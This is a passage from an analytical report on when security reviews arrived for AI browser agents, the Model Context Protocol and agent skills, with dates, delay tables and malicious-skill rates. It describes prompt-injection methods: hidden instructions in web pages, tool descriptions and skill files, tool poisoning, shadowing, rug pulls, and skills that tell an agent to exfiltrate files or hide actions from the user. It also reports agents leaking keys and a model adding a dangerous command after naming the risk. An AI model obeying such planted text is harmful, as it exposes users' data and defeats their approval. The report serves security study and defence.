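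One attack silently logged the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Another got around a list of approved websites. The agent was allowed to open Wikipedia, so the researchers told it to visit a made-up Wikipedia address that began with the user's name. The browser still had to look up the address, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups could read the name. The vendors declined to coordinate disclosure with Trail of Bits, which therefore didn't name their products, so readers couldn't tell whether their own browser was affected.

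Trail of Bits proposed extending the same-origin policy to agents. Under its rule, an agent that has read one website could send requests only to that site, and an agent that has read two or more could send none. This would block most of the thefts described above, but it would also stop an agent from comparing prices at two shops and then buying something. Google's lists allow that kind of task, but they rely on a model to decide which sites are relevant.

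In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers and extensions by asking each agent to read and act on test pages hosted on two separate domains. On Atlas in agent mode, they carried out a full attack in which one site stole data from another. They found that the same attack would be possible in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet if a prompt injection succeeded. Some agents could also read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Brave's assistant, Microsoft Edge and Firefox gave their agents less access and were safer, but could do less for the user. Microsoft helped fund the work.

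Roesner and Kohlbrenner examined what each browser would allow a hijacked agent to do, not how often attacks succeed. What a browser allows depends on its design and doesn't change each time a company retrains the model. Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings, but OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic hadn't replied by April, although the researchers had singled out Claude for Chrome as especially risky because an extension can insert its own code into web pages.

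*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* followed in June 2026. It measured how data crossed between sites in such browsers, concluded that the existing policy couldn't prevent this, and proposed a way to enforce that policy on agents.

The table gives the dates for the five finished products. It leaves out computer use because a review of that beta would partly describe whatever software a developer had built around it.

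| | Release | First disclosure | First systematic review | Review delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 23 January 2025 | February 2025 | 23 January 2025, by the company | None |
| Comet | July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | By 20 February 2026 | Up to about 7 months |
| Claude for Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 26 August 2025, by the company | 26 August 2025, by the company | None |
| Atlas | 21 October 2025 | By 23 October 2025 | By 15 April 2026 | Up to 176 days |
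| Chrome auto browse | January 2026 | By 15 April 2026 | By 15 April 2026 | Under 3 months |

The two delays of zero days depend on counting a company's review of its own product as an audit. Operator's system card has a good claim to count, because it sets out a threat model and a method and tests the whole product, including its monitor and confirmations. Anthropic's account of Claude for Chrome is shorter, and its threat model is less explicit. If only outside reviews count, the delay for Claude for Chrome rises to as much as 232 days. OpenAI shut Atlas down 292 days after release, and the Washington study appeared about 60% of the way through that period.

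### What testing achieved against an unsolved flaw

Anthropic and OpenAI couldn't remove prompt injection from their agents the way the TLS working group could remove an unsafe feature from its draft, because prompt injection comes from how language models read text. They could only use tests to estimate how often known attacks worked and to find out which safeguards helped.

The tests were still useful because they stopped particular attacks, such as the email that got Claude to delete a user's messages, before the public could encounter them. They also gave the companies reasons to block banking, require confirmations and start with few users. If the reports about Operator are right, concern about prompt injection also delayed its launch.

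But no published rule linked the test results to the decision to release. OpenAI would not deploy a model that scored above "medium" on risks such as helping to create biological weapons. The Operator card sets no comparable limit for prompt injection, so a reader can't tell whether 23% was a pass. Anthropic wanted its rates "much closer to zero" before offering Claude for Chrome more widely, but didn't give a number.

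Attack rates also go out of date. In November 2025, Anthropic reported significant progress since the pilot, measured with an internal attacker that combined techniques known to work. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a harder test, written by professional attackers, that has since replaced the original. On the harder test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 17.6% of the time with no extra safeguards and 16.7% with the best safeguards available in November. Readers of the November results couldn't have known that those safeguards made almost no difference to attacks Anthropic hadn't yet collected.

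### Defences in late 2026

Anthropic made the extension, now called Claude in Chrome, available on every paid plan in 2026. By then, no attack in the original test succeeded against its newest models, even without extra safeguards. On the harder test, attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time with no safeguards and never with all of them. The rate for Claude Fable 5 with all safeguards was 0.3%, and Anthropic reviewed those successes by hand and found they did little harm.

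Anthropic has used some of this improvement to let Claude act with less user approval. The pilot asked users to approve high-risk actions. In the general release, a classifier compares each action with the user's request and approves it if it seems safe, though users can turn this off. An unsafe action that the classifier approves by mistake may therefore go ahead without anyone seeing it.

OpenAI closed Atlas on 9 August 2026 and moved browsing into ChatGPT's desktop app and a Chrome extension, as OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* explains. The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) attributed the change to a wider effort to cut side projects. Because the new products have different access to the user's browser, reviewers have to start again.

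Outside researchers are still getting past the agents' defenses. In June 2026 the security firm LayerX presented agents with a game in which giving away private data was a legitimate move. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists Atlas and Comet among the targets. All six tools LayerX tested leaked data, and most of the vendors hadn't fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). Claude for Chrome was also among the agents that researchers broke during the ten days in July that Constantin described.

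LayerX needed only one working attack per product, while Anthropic's low attack success rates come from testing a fixed set of attacks on its own products. A well-known trick will now nearly always fail against the best-defended agents, but a skilled researcher with time to experiment may still succeed.

*BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, September 2026) reported that a malicious browser extension could manipulate the agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon, as well as Claude in Chrome. The attack doesn't rely on a malicious web page, but the attacker first has to get the user to install the extension, which can then use the agent's access.

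The other finding, from *AgentTell* (2026), involves no malicious instructions. The study ran agents built on six models through 9,760 sessions and examined whether one website could infer private information from another by watching the agent's choices. For example, if an agent checks a user's bank balance and then looks only at the cheapest laptops, the shop may learn something about the balance. A filter for planted instructions would not detect this, because the agent is doing what the user asked and no data passes directly between the sites.

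## The first year of the Model Context Protocol, 2024 to 2025

MCP is a specification that anyone can follow when building an AI application or a tool for one, so no single company could test every combination in advance or fix them all afterwards. A browsing agent, by contrast, has one maker, which can test it before launch and change it quickly. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and outsiders reviewed it about four months later, just as Anthropic's largest competitors were adopting it.

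### How MCP works

David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, told Stack Overflow (2026) that it grew out of his frustration at copying text in and out of prompts. They saw this as part of a wider problem, since every AI application needed its own connector for every data source, so 10 applications and 100 services would need 1,000 connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and service needs only one implementation, or 110 in total.

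Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024), the launch version, divides the work among three parts. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as Claude Desktop. A client is a connector inside the host. A server is a program that gives the host data or tools, such as access to a company's database. Clients and servers exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a simple format in which each response carries the ID of the request it answers.

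Suppose someone uses Claude Desktop with a server for Postgres, a database program. A question passes through the system like this:

1. Claude Desktop starts the server as a separate program on the user's computer, and a client connects to it.
2. The client requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain English and the inputs the tool accepts.
3. Claude Desktop adds the list to the text the model reads.
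4. The user asks how many customers signed up in October. The model works out from the descriptions which tool can answer this and writes a database query.
5. Claude Desktop asks the user for permission, and the client sends the call to the server.
6. The server runs the query and returns the result.
7. Claude Desktop adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model answers the user or calls another tool.

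Somebody else wrote the descriptions in step 3 and the result in step 7, so either can contain a prompt injection. ChatGPT plugins were vulnerable in the same two places, but OpenAI checked plugins before listing them. MCP had no equivalent check. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Hou et al., 2025) reported that in late March 2025 Anthropic still had no official marketplace and people found servers through independent directories.

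### Launch and adoption

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) on 25 November 2024, announcing it in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. It published the specification, software development kits (SDKs, libraries that save developers from writing the protocol code themselves) and ready-made servers for products such as Slack, GitHub and Google Drive. The payments company Block was already using MCP, and several makers of coding tools were adding it. At first, Claude Desktop could use only local servers. Willison (2024), in a piece also titled *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described these that day as extra processes that the app runs on the user's own machine.

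OpenAI adopted MCP, its rival Anthropic's protocol, on 26 March 2025. OpenAI's announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, covered the Agents SDK, its toolkit for building agents, and promised later support in the OpenAI API and ChatGPT's desktop app. VentureBeat reported that MCP's developers finalised a revised specification the same day and that Microsoft announced support alongside it. Google followed two weeks later, and TechCrunch reported its decision on 9 April, according to the reference list in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*.

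By then there were thousands of servers. On 27 March, Hou and colleagues counted 4,774 in MCP.so, the largest directory, and 320 in Anthropic's own collection. These counts can't be added together because a developer may list one server in several directories. In December 2025 the maintainers reported 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million SDK downloads a month (Model Context Protocol (2025)). Downloads overstate the number of developers because automated systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but the growth is real. The monthly figure had passed 400 million by July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

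### What the launch version left open

Under the launch specification, users were supposed to understand and approve every operation, and a host was supposed to get their consent before calling any tool, because a tool could run arbitrary code. These principles were weaker than they sound, because the specification gives words like MUST and SHOULD their formal meaning only in capitals, and the consent principles use a lower-case "must". The advice that developers build consent screens and access controls uses a capitalised SHOULD. The maintainers acknowledged that the protocol itself could not enforce any of this.

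The security section also didn't identify possible attackers or warn that a tool's description might be malicious. The IETF's 2003 guidelines would have required a list of attacks, including those the protocol didn't prevent, but they didn't apply because MCP was not an IETF standard.

The lack of a standard login was a more obvious gap. According to Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* (2024), the core protocol included neither authentication, which establishes who is making a request, nor authorization, which establishes what they may do. Each client and server could agree on their own scheme. Yet the launch version already let clients connect to servers over the web.

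Developers discussed the problem in *Authentication*, a thread on the project's GitHub page. One participant considered logins essentially solved for local servers, because users could store their credentials in the server's setup. Remote servers were harder, since each service behind them might require a different kind of credential. A project representative replied that the team had thought about this, but not enough to put anything in the specification. The representative sketched a possible design and conceded that it looked a lot like a version of OAuth.

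Other participants recommended using OAuth itself. A representative of Auth0, a company that sells login software, suggested treating each MCP server as an OAuth "resource server", which holds the data and leaves logins to a separate authorization server. Meanwhile, some people were already putting servers online. One developer found no way within MCP to share a hosted server securely with colleagues, so he or she wrote a proxy that sat in front of the server and checked logins.

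### Three revisions in 2025

The maintainers revised the specification three times in 2025. The table covers the changes that matter most for security.

| Revision | Change | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | An authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1 | MCP had no standard way to log in to a remote server |
| 26 March | Annotations that label a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive | Hosts had no standard way to tell which tools could do damage |
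| 18 June | Access tokens tied to a particular server | A malicious server could obtain a token and use it elsewhere |
| 18 June | MCP servers treated as OAuth resource servers, and a page of security best practices | Clients needed a standard way to find the right authorization server, and developers needed clearer advice |
| 25 November | A simpler way for clients to identify themselves | Many authorization servers would not register unknown clients |
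| 25 November | Logins in the user's browser for services behind an MCP server | Users might have to give passwords or API keys to the client |

Under the March revision, each server writes its own tool annotations, so a malicious server can label a destructive tool as read-only. The format's field names, such as "readOnlyHint", reflect this limit. Developers had nevertheless filed five proposals for further annotations by March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

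The token problem in June resembled the mix-up attack on OAuth. Suppose a user connects to a malicious MCP server that names an honest company's authorization server as its own. The client sends the user there to log in, receives an access token and passes it to the malicious server, which can use it at the honest company. To prevent this, the June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires clients to name the server they want the token for. The token should then work only at that server, if the authorization server records the restriction and other servers check it.

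The November changes came mostly from developers' complaints. Under the earlier method, a client automatically registered itself with any authorization server it hadn't used before. Many authorization servers don't allow this, so people building MCP servers had to write their own go-between, which Model Context Protocol's *One Year of MCP* (2025) calls complex and error-prone. In the new method, a client's ID is the web address of a document describing the client, which the authorization server can read.

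Soria Parra (2025), in *Update on the Next MCP Protocol Release*, announced that client and SDK maintainers would have 14 days in November to test a release candidate, a frozen draft of the new version. Two weeks is long enough to discover that existing software breaks, but short for a security review. The TLS working group's triage team typically has a month just to advise whether a change needs formal analysis.

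Authorization was still optional after the third revision. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) recommends the authorization framework for servers reached over the web, but the framework does not cover local servers. None of the changes listed in the three changelogs stopped a server from putting instructions to the model in a tool's description.

### Tool poisoning

Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, described a weakness in MCP on 1 April 2025, six days after OpenAI adopted the protocol. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) called attacks that exploit it "tool poisoning". The model reads a tool's whole description, while the user normally sees only a short version or the tool's name.

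The company's researchers tested two attacks on Cursor, a popular AI code editor. In the first, they wrote a tool that added two numbers. In its description, they instructed the model to read private files and include their contents when it called the tool. When asked for a sum, Cursor's agent read a file that can hold the credentials for other MCP servers, along with a private key for logging in to other computers, and sent both to the malicious server. Cursor asked for the user's approval before calling the tool, but its approval window, even when expanded, didn't show everything the agent was about to send.

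In its second test, Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack it called shadowing. It connected Cursor to two servers, a trusted one that sent email and a malicious one that again offered a tool for adding numbers. That tool's description contained false instructions about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to email a particular person, it sent the email to the attacker instead. The agent never called the malicious tool, so a user reading the log would have seen only the trusted one.

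A server can also show harmless descriptions until the user approves it and then change them, which the researchers called a rug pull. They recommended that clients show users the full descriptions and store a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. They also called for stricter limits on data moving between servers and suggested their own product as one way to impose them.

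That April, Willison blamed these attacks on the model's tendency to act on any convincing text it receives. MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, so a single conversation may give a model private data, instructions from a stranger and a way to send data out.

On 21 April, Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* examined which of MCP's protections such an attack defeats. The consent principle assumes that a tool can do harm only when somebody calls it, but the client loads every tool's description as soon as it connects. MCP hosts also keep servers apart so that one can't send messages to another, but a malicious server can get the model to pass messages on.

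The auditors demonstrated this with a description containing the false claim that every command on the user's computer needed extra text in front of it. That text gave everyone else on the machine access to the user's files. Claude Desktop and the other applications tested added it to commands they ran through other tools. Trail of Bits also doubted that human approval would stop such attacks, because some code editors let users switch approval off and people often ask an AI for help with commands they don't understand well enough to check.

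Invariant Labs had already shown that a tool could carry out an attack without being called, so the later post mainly added the analysis. Both posts count as disclosures under the definitions used here. They demonstrated one kind of attack on a few applications, but did not report success rates or examine the rest of the protocol.

### The first academic reviews

Hou and colleagues' paper appeared at the end of March, a day or more before the Invariant Labs post. It divided an MCP server's life into creation, operation and update, and described three risks in each phase. During creation, for instance, an attacker might register a server under almost the same name as a well-known one, or distribute an installer containing malicious code. During updates, a revoked access key might keep working.

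The researchers drew most of the nine risks from experience with other software, such as package registries and team chat, but they also ran some experiments. A client was more likely to choose a tool if the tool's description included an instruction to prefer it, even if the tool was worse than the alternatives or potentially harmful. Expedia's ChatGPT plugin had used the same trick in 2023.

The March version of the paper by Hou and colleagues organises risks by phase of a server's life and gives less detail about the attackers. A later version adds a fourth phase, sorts 16 threats by type of attacker and tests them in case studies. A strict reader might accept only the later version as a systematic review. The March version is the first review in the dates below because it has a method and covers the server's whole life.

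In April, Radosevich and Halloran (2025), two researchers at the technology contractor Leidos, published *MCP Safety Audit*. They connected Claude 3.7 and Llama 3.3 to standard MCP servers and tried to make the models plant malicious code, open the computer to an attacker, or steal credentials. None of the servers was malicious. The attacks misused ordinary tools, such as one for editing files.

The models' refusals were inconsistent. Claude refused to add a disguised command that would have let an attacker take control of the computer, but it mentioned the danger of a similar, undisguised command and added it anyway. Llama refused only when a request contained an openly hostile word such as "hack" or "steal". The researchers warned that a developer who saw a model refuse a few obvious attacks might wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

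In those tests the attacker had to type the request on the victim's computer, which makes the threat small in most settings. A second set of tests removed that condition. The attacker published a file about a certain subject with commands hidden in it, and the victim later saved the file in a database that Claude could search. When the victim told Claude to look up the subject and act on what it found, Claude located the victim's access keys for OpenAI and Hugging Face and posted them to the whole company on Slack. The victim's instruction helped the attack considerably, because it authorised Claude to carry out whatever the search returned.

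The paper also introduced a scanner that used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a server, search for similar cases and suggest fixes. It produced a report in less than a minute and found the weaknesses behind the researchers' own attacks. The test was limited because the scanner examined only servers the researchers had already broken.

Another review that April, *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), examined threats to seven layers of an AI system, from the underlying model to interactions with people and other agents. Within about a month of OpenAI's announcement, developers could read several broad accounts of possible security problems.

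### Exposed servers and a flaw in mcp-remote

These studies examined what an attacker could do through MCP. In July 2025, the security company Knostic looked at how people had set up their servers. It found 1,862 MCP servers using Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Its researchers checked 119 of the servers by hand, and all 119 listed their tools to a visitor who had not logged in.

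Knostic's researchers did not call the tools they found listed, so their scan can't show how many servers would have exposed private data. Some servers may have let strangers see their tools but not use them, and some may have offered only public information. The scan does show that no server in the sample used the authorization framework, by then four months old, to hide its tools from strangers.

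The same month, the security company JFrog disclosed CVE-2025-6514, a flaw in a program called mcp-remote. (CVE numbers identify publicly known software flaws.) Many AI applications could still use only local servers, so mcp-remote acted as a local server and relayed their messages to remote ones. People had downloaded the program more than 437,000 times.

The flaw was in the login step. A remote server sends the client the address of its login page, and mcp-remote passed that address to the operating system to open. A malicious server could send an address that made the user's computer run commands, and on Windows the attacker had full control over which commands ran. The flaw scored 9.6 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.1.16 fixed it.

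A review of the MCP specification would not have found this bug, just as a review of the Heartbeat extension's specification could not have found Heartbleed. But the MCP specification did contribute to the bug indirectly. Developers needed a bridge like mcp-remote because MCP applications had started with local servers, and the vulnerable code handled the login process that the March revision had introduced.

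### Specification, implementation and model

*Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) observes that MCP has both ordinary software flaws and new ones that depend on how a model interprets text. It helps to separate these flaws by who can fix them.

| Flaw in | Examples from 2025 | Who can repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | No authorization framework before March; tokens a malicious server could use elsewhere before June | The maintainers, followed by every developer who built on the old text |
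| An implementation | mcp-remote's handling of login addresses; Cursor's incomplete approval window | The developer of that program |
| The model | Obeying instructions in a tool's description; refusing a dangerous command in one form and accepting it in another | The model's developer, who can make attacks fail more often but can't rule them out |

The exposed servers don't fit neatly into one row. Their operators left them open, and the specification allowed it.

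Tool poisoning involves all three. Invariant Labs presented it as a flaw in MCP's basic mechanics, which is partly right, because the protocol passed tool descriptions from strangers to the model and left clients to notice any later changes. Cursor made the attack easier by hiding what the agent was sending. But any such system has to describe its tools to the model, and as long as models can't reliably distinguish a description from an order, a better specification can only limit the damage.

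The specification's main safeguard for tool calls is human approval, which remained a recommendation in the November 2025 revision. According to the revision's tools page (Model Context Protocol, 2025), a person SHOULD always be in the loop, but developers may design the approval step as they like.

### The maintainers' case for starting small

In the Model Context Protocol's anniversary post, maintainer Tadas Antanavicius described a focus on "not designing ahead of need" and wrote that it gave hobbyists a voice alongside large companies. Another maintainer, Ola Hungerford, wrote there that looseness had allowed the project to move quickly. A small specification is easier to implement, and developers who have used it can report which features they need. AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2* describes the early arrangement as straightforward, with users downloading servers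 and running them on their own machines.

This is a good argument where logins are concerned. Local servers rarely needed a new login system, and the team's first idea for remote servers was a custom scheme that would have duplicated OAuth. Waiting gave people who knew OAuth time to propose something better. The suggestion to treat MCP servers as resource servers appeared in the GitHub discussion before the first authorization framework was finished, and it became part of the specification in June 2025.

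The need was foreseeable, though, because the launch version already let clients connect over the web and Anthropic's announcement promised tools for remote servers "soon". Moving quickly also wasted some work. The March revision let clients combine several requests in one message, and the June revision removed that feature 84 days later.

The argument is weaker for tool poisoning, which doesn't depend on remote servers. The files that Cursor's agent gave away were on the user's own computer. In September 2023, long before MCP's launch, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner had also shown that a ChatGPT plugin's description could change the model's behaviour even if nobody used the plugin. A reviewer who compared that study with a draft of MCP would probably have noticed the same mechanism in both.

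### How late the reviews were

| | MCP |
|---|---|
| Release | 25 November 2024 |
| First disclosure | By 1 April 2025 |
| First systematic review | End of March 2025 |
| Wide adoption | From 26 March 2025, when OpenAI announced support |
| First fix | 26 March 2025 for the missing authorization framework; no fix for tool poisoning in the 2025 revisions |
| Review delay | About four months |

The Invariant Labs post came 127 days after MCP's release, which is not a long delay. The first systematic review of ChatGPT plugins came 180 days after their release. Clark and colleagues found a similar delay in ordinary software, where the median time to the first exploitable flaw was 110 days.

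The delay mattered more than its length suggests, because the safety research appeared just as large companies were adopting MCP. Hou and colleagues' paper came out days after OpenAI and Microsoft announced their support, too late to affect either decision. Google followed eight days after the tool poisoning disclosure, though it had probably been preparing the move for some time. Once these companies were building on MCP, any change that broke existing software would have made work for all of them and for the developers of several thousand servers.

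The reviews came fairly early relative to MCP's use. Monthly SDK downloads quadrupled in 2026, so most of MCP's exposure so far has come after the first warnings. Developers who started in the summer of 2025 could read about tool poisoning before they wrote any code, and the maintainers had fixed the token problem by June. Such fixes took longer to come into use. In January 2026, two months after the November revision, Stack Overflow (2026) still described the June version as more widely implemented than the November one.

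## Agent skills, 2025 to 2026

An agent skill is a set of written instructions for a job, which the agent carries out mostly with the tools it already has, whereas an MCP server gives it new tools. Anthropic released skills in October 2025. The first large security study of them appeared three months later, when public registries held a small fraction of the skills they list now. Even so, by February 2026 attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills to one popular registry.

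### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with a text file called SKILL.md inside. The file gives the skill's name and a short description, then instructions in plain language. The folder can also contain scripts and reference documents. For example, a skill for summarising spreadsheets might explain what a good summary includes and supply a Python script that adds up the columns.

An agent first loads only the names and descriptions of its installed skills. When a task seems to match one of them, it reads that skill's instructions, and it opens the skill's other files or runs its scripts only when it needs them. An agent can therefore have thousands of skills available without filling its model's context window.

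A user installs a skill by copying its folder to a place where the agent looks for skills. The skill's instructions can then direct the agent to do anything it can do, and the scripts run with the agent's access. For a coding agent, that often includes the command line, the user's files, the internet and saved passwords. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, stress that the skill gains no privilege the agent lacked. The danger is that a stranger can influence how the agent uses its privileges.

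The format's "allowed-tools" field lists tools that the agent may use without asking the user first. Despite its name, it doesn't limit the agent to those tools. In at least one major agent, unlisted tools still work.

An attacker can put the harmful part of a skill in a script or in the instructions, and an attack through instructions needs no malicious code. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a spreadsheet skill whose last step directs the agent to "validate" the file by uploading it to an outside address.

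Anthropic warned in its documentation that skills could introduce vulnerabilities and advised users to install them only from trusted sources. In October 2025, David Schmotz and two colleagues demonstrated that instructions in a skill could get past the safeguards of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In December, the research team Cato CTRL showed that a skill for making GIFs could silently download and run ransomware. Once the user approves such a skill, it can read files, download code and open network connections without asking again.

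### How skills spread

Anthropic released skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December, according to its update to *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). By then, competitors were already using the format. An Anthropic product manager told VentureBeat that Microsoft had adopted skills (*Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*), and The Decoder reported that OpenAI had too (*Anthropic publishes Agent Skills as an open standard for AI platforms*). Google's Gemini CLI also supported them. By March 2026, so did Goose, another agent, according to *Agent Skills* (Cano Gabarda, 2026).

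The format was easy to adopt because it has few requirements. The day after the standard came out, Willison (2025) wrote in *Agent Skills* that anyone could read the whole specification in a few minutes. He liked its brevity but called it "heavily under-specified".

Agent skills had no official central registry, so third parties built their own. SkillsMP and skills.rest collected skills from GitHub and did not require a security review. ClawHub accepts direct uploads of skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. People connected OpenClaw to their work chats, social media and financial accounts, so a malicious skill could do a lot of damage.

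ClawHub held fewer than 4,000 skills in early February 2026 and 18,412 on 9 March. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 on 22 June, 63% of which dated from March and April. Growth then slowed, and the registry had 68,096 skills in mid-July.

### Three studies and three rates

Yi Liu was a lead author of two large studies of SkillsMP and skills.rest. For one of them, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. A rule-based scanner and a set of machine-learning filters flagged 12,847 with suspicious features, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then checked each of these for vulnerabilities. The final count was 8,126 vulnerable skills, or 26.1% of the 31,132. The team published its results on 15 January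 2026.

"Vulnerability" here covered malware, careless code and risky habits. Almost half of the flagged skills, 12.8% of the total, had only low-severity problems, such as downloading a software package without specifying a version. Another 8.1% had problems that could be careless or deliberate. The remaining 5.2% had patterns, such as disguised code, that the researchers thought strongly suggested malice. They reviewed the 87 most dangerous-looking skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23, or 0.07% of the skills they analysed, but they didn't review all the others this way.

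Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted only malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, which appeared in February under the title *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*. In January they collected 98,380 skills from the same two registries and searched them for 14 suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated environment stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did with files and the network. Of these, 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers examined each of the 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the collection.

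One of the 157 was a calculator that secretly gave an attacker control of the user's computer. Another instructed the agent to copy an attacker on emails without telling the user. A third was a near-exact copy of a legitimate presentation skill, with three added lines that led the agent to run a script that uploaded the user's files. One publisher produced 85 of the 157, each imitating a different brand.

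*ClawdPwned*, an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, assessed 2,556 OpenClaw skills against a list of ten major risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. It judged 49 of them, or 1.9%, likely malicious. One collected full credit card details. Another ran several Reddit accounts at once to manipulate votes, which harms other Reddit users more than the person who installed the skill.

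| | Liu, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Chen and colleagues | *ClawdPwned* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills examined | 31,132 from SkillsMP and skills.rest | 98,380 from SkillsMP and skills.rest | 2,556 from OpenClaw's registry |
| What counted | Any vulnerability, deliberate or not | Malicious behaviour, checked by running suspicious skills | Likely malice, judged against OWASP's risk list |
| Skills found | 8,126 | 157 | 49 |
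| Rate | 26.1% | 0.16% | 1.9% |

### Why the rates differ

Most of the gap between 26.1% and 0.16% comes from different definitions. For example, a skill that downloads a package without specifying the version counts towards the higher figure but not the lower one.

Detector errors matter too, especially when the thing being counted is rare. Liu, Wang and colleagues compared their detector's verdicts with labels that two security researchers had given 200 skills by hand. The detector caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills (its sensitivity, $Se$) and correctly cleared 94.2% of the rest (its specificity, $Sp$). A standard correction uses these figures to estimate the true rate $p$ from the flagged rate $q$:

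$$p = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.261 + 0.942 - 1}{0.825 + 0.942 - 1} \approx 0.265$$

The missed skills and false alarms nearly cancel out, so the estimate barely changes. After allowing for sampling and the language model's inconsistent answers, the researchers estimate that the true rate is between 23% and 30%.

The same error rates would make a count of malware far too high. Suppose 160 of 100,000 skills are malicious. A detector this accurate would catch 132 of them but also flag about 5,800 harmless skills, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. Liu, Chen and colleagues had a similar problem in practice. When they used pattern matching alone, at most 1.1% of the alarms were correct, so they ran the suspicious skills.

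Running the skills created a different error because the tests could miss malicious ones. Each test lasted no more than a minute, and the team never ran the 94,093 skills that had matched no pattern. When they re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates, 93.2% contained triggers that had not gone off during the test. If every such trigger among the unconfirmed candidates were malicious, the overall rate would be about 4%. Many of these triggers were probably harmless, but the researchers reasonably call 157 a lower bound on the number of malicious skills.

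A later count by Yang and colleagues put the rate lower, at about 0.10%. They checked the same 157 skills against their own definition, which required evidence that the author meant to harm the user, and confirmed only 95. They reclassified 34 as benign and the other 28 as risky or of uncertain intent. All 157 had already passed a review by two people, so careful reviewers can disagree about more than a third of the cases.

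The 1.9% comes from a different registry, but even audits of that registry found different rates. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues), a study by the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, which is also 1.9%. Nearly all of these skills came from ClawHub. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit by Koi Research that found 341 among 2,857, or 11.9%. Koi called the attack ClawHavoc and later raised its count to 824.

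Bulk uploads may explain part of this disagreement, since one attacker can change a small registry's rate of malicious skills within days. Of 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench* (2026), 86.3% used the same trick of asking the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. After Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from that collection, 193 skills remained.

*SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's March estimate that ClawHub had more than 800 malicious skills, or roughly 20% of the registry. That percentage fits the registry's size in early February, but 800 would be about 4% of the 18,412 skills it held on 9 March.

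### A study before the surge

According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, the number of new skills per day was flat until mid-January 2026, then rose steeply to several hundred by early February. Liu, Wang and colleagues published their warning on 15 January, just before the surge.

Other data suggest some of the growth came earlier. SkillsMP listed 15,082 skills in the December collection and 73,193 in January's. Some of the added skills may be older ones that SkillsMP had only just found on GitHub. The order is clearer at ClawHub, where the large malware campaign took place, because nearly all of the registry's growth followed the study.

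| | Agent skills |
|---|---|
| Release | 16 October 2025 |
| First disclosure | By the end of October 2025 |
| First systematic review | 15 January 2026 |
| Wide adoption | From late January 2026, when publication surged |
| First fix | By March 2026, automatic scanning at several registries; still no enforceable permission list in October 2026 |
| Review delay | 91 days |

Liu, Wang and colleagues had asked for permission systems and compulsory security checks. Anthropic, which wrote the specification, could have replaced "allowed-tools" with a list of permissions that agents had to enforce. It could hardly have done so in two weeks, since several other companies would have had to change their agents too. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for the months that followed. By October 2026, the standard's repository contained at least four proposals for declaring what a skill needs, and Pandey and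 colleagues still described the existing "allowed-tools" field as close to useless for security.

The companies that make agents had the most power to limit harm. They decide whether a skill's script can read saved passwords or connect to the internet, and a restriction in the agent protects users wherever the skill came from. But many skills exist to connect to outside services, so strict limits would break them. The alternative is to ask the user for permission each time, but people who see many requests tend to approve them without reading them.

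Registries could have acted fastest. The researchers had reported their high-risk findings before publication, and the registries removed more than a hundred skills. A simple check when skills were listed could have caught more. Comparing skills with one another would have exposed the 85 brand imitations that Liu, Chen and colleagues found on SkillsMP, because they shared 26 identical lines.

Liu, Wang and colleagues had not studied ClawHub, so its operators received no list of bad skills and would have had to recognise that a paper about two other registries applied to them. ClawHub now uses SkillSpector, a scanner from the chipmaker NVIDIA whose method, according to Koc and colleagues, builds on the January study. The scanner was running by the end of May, after most of the surge.

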